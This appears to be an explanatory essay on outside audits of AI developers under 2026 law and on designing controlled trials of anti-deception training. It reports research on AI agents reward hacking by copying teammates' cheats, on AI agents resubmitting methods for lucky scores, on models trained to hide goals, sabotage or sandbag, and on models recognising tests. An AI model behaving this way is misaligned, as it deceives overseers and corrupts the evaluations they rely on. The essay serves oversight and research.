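Capping an insurer's liability also weakens its incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer's liability is capped at $10 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, even if spending $50 million would be well worth it for everybody else.

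The two proposals can work together. Insurers would need somebody to examine the models before setting a price, and Brundage expects that insurers and large customers may be the ones who demand audits. An insurer would also be a better client for an auditor than a developer would, because the insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has the most direct requirement for outside testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it and use it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

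Companies that have signed the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must have qualified independent evaluators assess such models, and must give them enough access, information and time. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute notes that a company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it shows that its model is as safe as one already found acceptable, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable search.

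The second exemption could prove important because a shortage of qualified evaluators would make it easier for companies to say they had searched and found nobody. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees these models as small and the supply of qualified evaluators as even smaller.

No US law yet in force requires an outside audit. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley (2026) confirms that neither requires an independent audit.

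Illinois will be the first state to require audits of AI developers, under a law the governor signed in July 2026. The annual audits begin in January 2028. The law covers developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computation. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and, according to Wilson Sonsini, must receive unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

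But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan works. A hospital could pass a similar audit by inducing insulin comas exactly as its manual prescribed. The developer hires the auditor and can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security before anyone else reads it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't explicitly give the state a right to see the full version. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company covered.

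Connecticut has also created a pilot scheme for up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. Virginia is studying the idea, and a California bill that would have offered stronger legal protection failed.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, partly to replace differing state rules with a national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee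 this Summer*, 2026).

Supporters disagree about what the verifiers would do. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom promised that an earlier draft of the bill would bring independent crash tests of AI products, not just audits of whether companies had kept their word. LawAI says the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would audit developers' risk management, which sounds closer to the Illinois audit than to a crash test.

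The federal government has intervened without such a law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of advanced models using criteria it had not specified. Outsiders can't check whether those decisions were right, and developers can't know in advance which test results would change them.

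## What would a controlled trial of an AI safety method look like?

A controlled trial of a safety method would compare several models that received the method with several that did not, and the judges would not know which were which. Researchers have already carried out almost every part of such a trial, though mostly on small models and rarely together in one study.

Suppose a company has a training step meant to reduce deception. It trains a model on examples of AI agents admitting that they could not finish a task, and the company believes this stops the model from claiming to have done work it hasn't.

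### Registering the claim

Before training anything, the company publishes the claim it wants to test. It might predict that on programming tasks with no solution, models with the step will falsely report success at most half as often as models without it. It also publishes the number of models, the definition of a false report and the analysis code. Publishing all this in advance prevents the company from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results. The paperwork takes only days, but the company can no longer keep quiet about a failure, which it may see as the bigger drawback.

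The company also needs a second outcome, because a model that always reports failure will never falsely claim success. The company could count how often the models report failure on tasks they completed. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, includes a checklist with similar advice. The checklist recommends showing that a change affects the target behaviour more than closely related behaviour, and naming a competing explanation the researchers tried to rule out.

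*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating, with about 20,000 agents in total. Each protocol fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis code before the experiment began, and gave a predicted range for the result. Vaid kept the protocols in the project's repository and plans to release them with the published article. A public register would be better because it would also reveal any experiments that a researcher ran but did not report.

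### Training the two groups

The company then makes ten copies of a partly trained model, gives each its own random seed, and randomly picks five to get the step. If the step does nothing, the ten models will differ only by luck, and every group of five is equally likely to be the five most honest. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so the chance that all five models with the step are more honest than the other five is 1 in 252.

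| Models in each group | Chance that every model with a useless step beats every model without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 2 | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| 3 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 5 | 1/252 ≈ 0.4% |

If the company trained only one model with the step and one without it, a useless step would look helpful half the time. Training more models of each kind protects the company from mistaking a lucky run for an effective method, but it multiplies the cost of training.

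A controlled trial on small models would take little computing time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Each method used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, a chip used to train AI. Ten such runs would take about five hours on the same chip.

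The five control models should get a sham version of the step, with the same tasks and amount of training but with answers that teach nothing about admitting failure. Otherwise the company can't tell whether the honest examples helped or whether any extra training on programming would have done the same. This requires writing a second set of examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes this kind of control in a study of training that makes models worse. All but one of the harmful training sets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and format. On the study's measure of deception, the harmful sets shifted the models by +0.429 on average, and the harmless sets by −0.114. A before-and-after comparison would have put the effect of the harmful answers at 0.429, but comparison with the harmless sets puts it at 0.543.

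Because both groups start from the same model and train for the same length of time, they should be about equally capable, but the company has to check. A model that has become worse at programming may make fewer false claims only because it attempts less. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original model's. That rule detects only large losses. On a test of 200 questions where the original model gets 60% right, a trained model could drop to 47% and still pass, because the intervals would just overlap. A better trial would register the largest acceptable loss, say 2 points, and use enough questions to rule out a bigger one, probably thousands.

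The company should also keep all ten models in the analysis. If it dropped the ones that had lost ability, it would make the same mistake as a therapist who counts only the patients who stayed.

### Judging the answers

Each model gets a code name, and the judges see the answers of all ten in random order. This takes little effort and keeps the judges' expectations out of the results, but the models' style may still reveal the groups. The judges should also guess which group each answer came from. If they are right much more than half the time, they weren't really blind.

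In Vaid's experiments, a program flagged possible cheating. AI judges blinded to the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, more than 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

Someone other than the developer should write the tests, since a developer may have shaped its training around the tests it already uses. Outsiders need time and money to build new tests, and a test loses much of its value once developers have seen it. Chen and colleagues hid one test for each kind of misbehaviour from the AI agents inventing the methods. On these hidden tests, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. When the agents worked towards only one visible test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

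That result is encouraging, but it came from a search for good methods, not a trial. Each winning method was picked from about 150 candidates, so its score on the visible tests is partly luck. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, an AI agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. A trial of only the winning method, with newly trained models, would remove the advantage of a lucky score.

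The tests should also cover different settings. Vaid found that agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, but 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed the automatic check. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

A control group offers no protection if the training step makes five of the ten models better at recognising tests, as happened in OpenAI's work on scheming. Evaluators therefore need to measure evaluation awareness in both groups. In a later experiment with a version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased the model's awareness of being tested.

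Finally, outsiders keep the list that links code names to groups. They run the registered analysis and only then tell the company which models had the step. This prevents the company from adjusting the analysis to get the answer it wants, but the company has to accept a delay and trust outsiders with unreleased models.

### Testing again after release

False reports on invented programming tasks are a surrogate for deception in real work, so the evaluators need to count false reports again once people use the model. The most direct way would be to give a randomly chosen group of users a model without the step. This is as fair as a drug trial if nobody knows whether the step works. But once the earlier results look good, the company would be knowingly giving some people a less honest model.

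A company could randomly choose the order in which customers get a new version of its model. Those still waiting would be the control group, and everyone would eventually get the new version. The company would have to release the model more slowly and get permission to examine users' work. Checking that work would be expensive, because users often won't notice false claims.

### When a second training run costs too much

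Registration and blinding cost about the same whatever the size of the model. Repeated training is the part of a trial most likely to be impractical for the largest models, especially if the safety method applies from the start of training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions about situations the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on other questions.

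Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and each run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time. Their error bars show how much the results varied with the format of the questions, not how much they would vary between training runs. A fall of 36 points is probably too large to be due to chance in training. But adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the share only from 45% to 51%, which could easily come from one unusual run.

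At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, one of these runs costs $40,000. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model reads:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

The threshold in the Illinois audit law, 10²⁶ calculations, is about 4,400 times as high. At the same price per calculation, one run of that size would cost about $175 million, and ten would cost about $1.75 billion. The runs would also occupy hardware the company wants for its next model.

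A cheaper design splits the models late in training. Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only during the last 10% of training kept most of the benefit. A company could train one model for the first 90%, make ten copies and finish each of them separately. Measured in full training runs, the cost would be

0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9

instead of 10. The weakness is that all ten copies share whatever luck occurred in the first 90%, so the result might not hold for a new model trained from the beginning.

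Training against deception usually comes near the end of a model's training, and a late step can take little time and data even for a leading model. Chen and colleagues started with an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write new training data for it. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best needed only about 2,400 examples. It brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

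Another partial design is to run the full trial on small models and a single comparison on the largest. Chen and colleagues found that their chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original models. This is useful evidence, but some current models are hundreds of times larger than the originals.

A company with several safety steps can also save money by testing them together. Three steps, each either present or absent, make eight combinations. If the company trains one model for each combination, four models will have any given step and four will not. Three separate trials with groups of that size would need 24 models. Comparing the two groups' averages can mislead, though, if one step works only when another is absent.

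### Would the test notice a deceptive model?

If the trial finds no difference, the step may be useless or the test may be unable to detect deception. The company can check whether the test works by adding a model it has trained to deceive, without telling the judges. If the judges miss it, the trial lacks assay sensitivity.

Anthropic tried this idea in a 2025 exercise. It trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the goal. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

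People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the exercise while developing these agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar flaw.

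AuditBench extends the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted flaws, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. When an AI investigator could only converse with the models, it named the flaw in 35.5% of runs, with ten guesses per run. Its success rate rose to 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied prompts. But every model in AuditBench has a flaw, so these results can't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a harmless model.

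Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in their study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A member of the team who also audits real Claude models used reports and transcripts from an automated auditor, and identified all five correctly within two hours. Somebody guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that three were saboteurs.

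The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three, because the evidence against the other two was lost in averages over thousands of transcripts. The exercise was also fairly easy, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Concealment makes detection much harder. In an exercise run by AISI and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless decoys.

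### A randomised trial with people

Some safety questions are about what people can do with a model, so trials that address them have to randomise people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

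The registered main outcome was whether a participant completed three linked tasks that imitate the production of a virus. Assessors who did not know which group each participant was in judged the work. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial therefore found no significant benefit from AI, but the interval includes both a success rate three quarters lower than the control group's and one more than two and a half times as high. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). The pooled analysis is weaker evidence because Hong and colleagues planned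 it after seeing how few people had finished.

The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the comparison. Over the course of the study, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. This is a good reason for caution about what participants in Anthropic's biology exercise said about how much the model helped.

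Trials with people are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but they tested models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's. A developer could still use the same design to test a safeguard by giving one group a model with a filter and the other group the same model without it.

### Guidelines for trials and reports

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers 33 guidelines based on five principles. The principles concern whether the outcome measures what the researchers say it does, whether AI caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics are strong enough, and whether other people can check and repeat the work.

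Under the guidelines, researchers choose one main outcome in advance, use blinded graders, keep the model version fixed and disclose any support from AI companies. They need a p-value below 0.005 for a new claim, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. The ten-model deception trial could meet this threshold only if every model with the step did better than every model without it and the test looked only for improvement.

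The guidelines also grade openness in four levels. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second, they share their data and code. At the third, an independent party verifies the materials, and at the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

OpenAI published its own list in the same month, for reports by outside evaluators. A report should describe:

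- the claim under test
- the content of the test
- the exact system, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget of time, computation and attempts
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- the checks for problems that could distort the result

Those problems include cheating, refusals, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and test questions the model has already seen. OpenAI also recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for each system when comparing systems. These requirements are sensible, but an evaluator could meet them all without a control group or a registered outcome.

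Neither document fully covers the deception trial. The May guidelines apply to trials that randomise people, and OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misalignment. Researchers could adapt much of the guidelines' advice by treating each training run as a participant.

### What randomisation cannot show

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that randomisation shows what caused a difference, but not whether the researchers measured the right outcome. For example, a trial can show that doctors save time when AI writes their patient summaries, but it can't show that the summaries are accurate unless somebody checks them.

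An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, cited by Mukundan and colleagues, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Students who could use a general-purpose version of GPT-4 did better on math practice problems. When they lost access to it, they did worse than students who had never had it. Researchers who measured only the practice scores would have concluded that the AI helped students learn.

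The deception trial has the same weakness. The training step might stop models from falsely claiming to have finished programming tasks but not from misleading users in other ways, such as leaving out bad news. Training 100 models in each group would not reveal this. The evaluators would have to measure several kinds of deception and check whether models that do well on the tests also deceive people less in real work.

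A trial result also depends on the whole setup that the researchers tested. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of doctors who diagnose patients better with AI, partly because they correct its mistakes. Their better diagnoses don't show that the AI could safely work alone. Similarly, a training step that reduces deception in a model with strong safety training may do much less in a model without that safety training.
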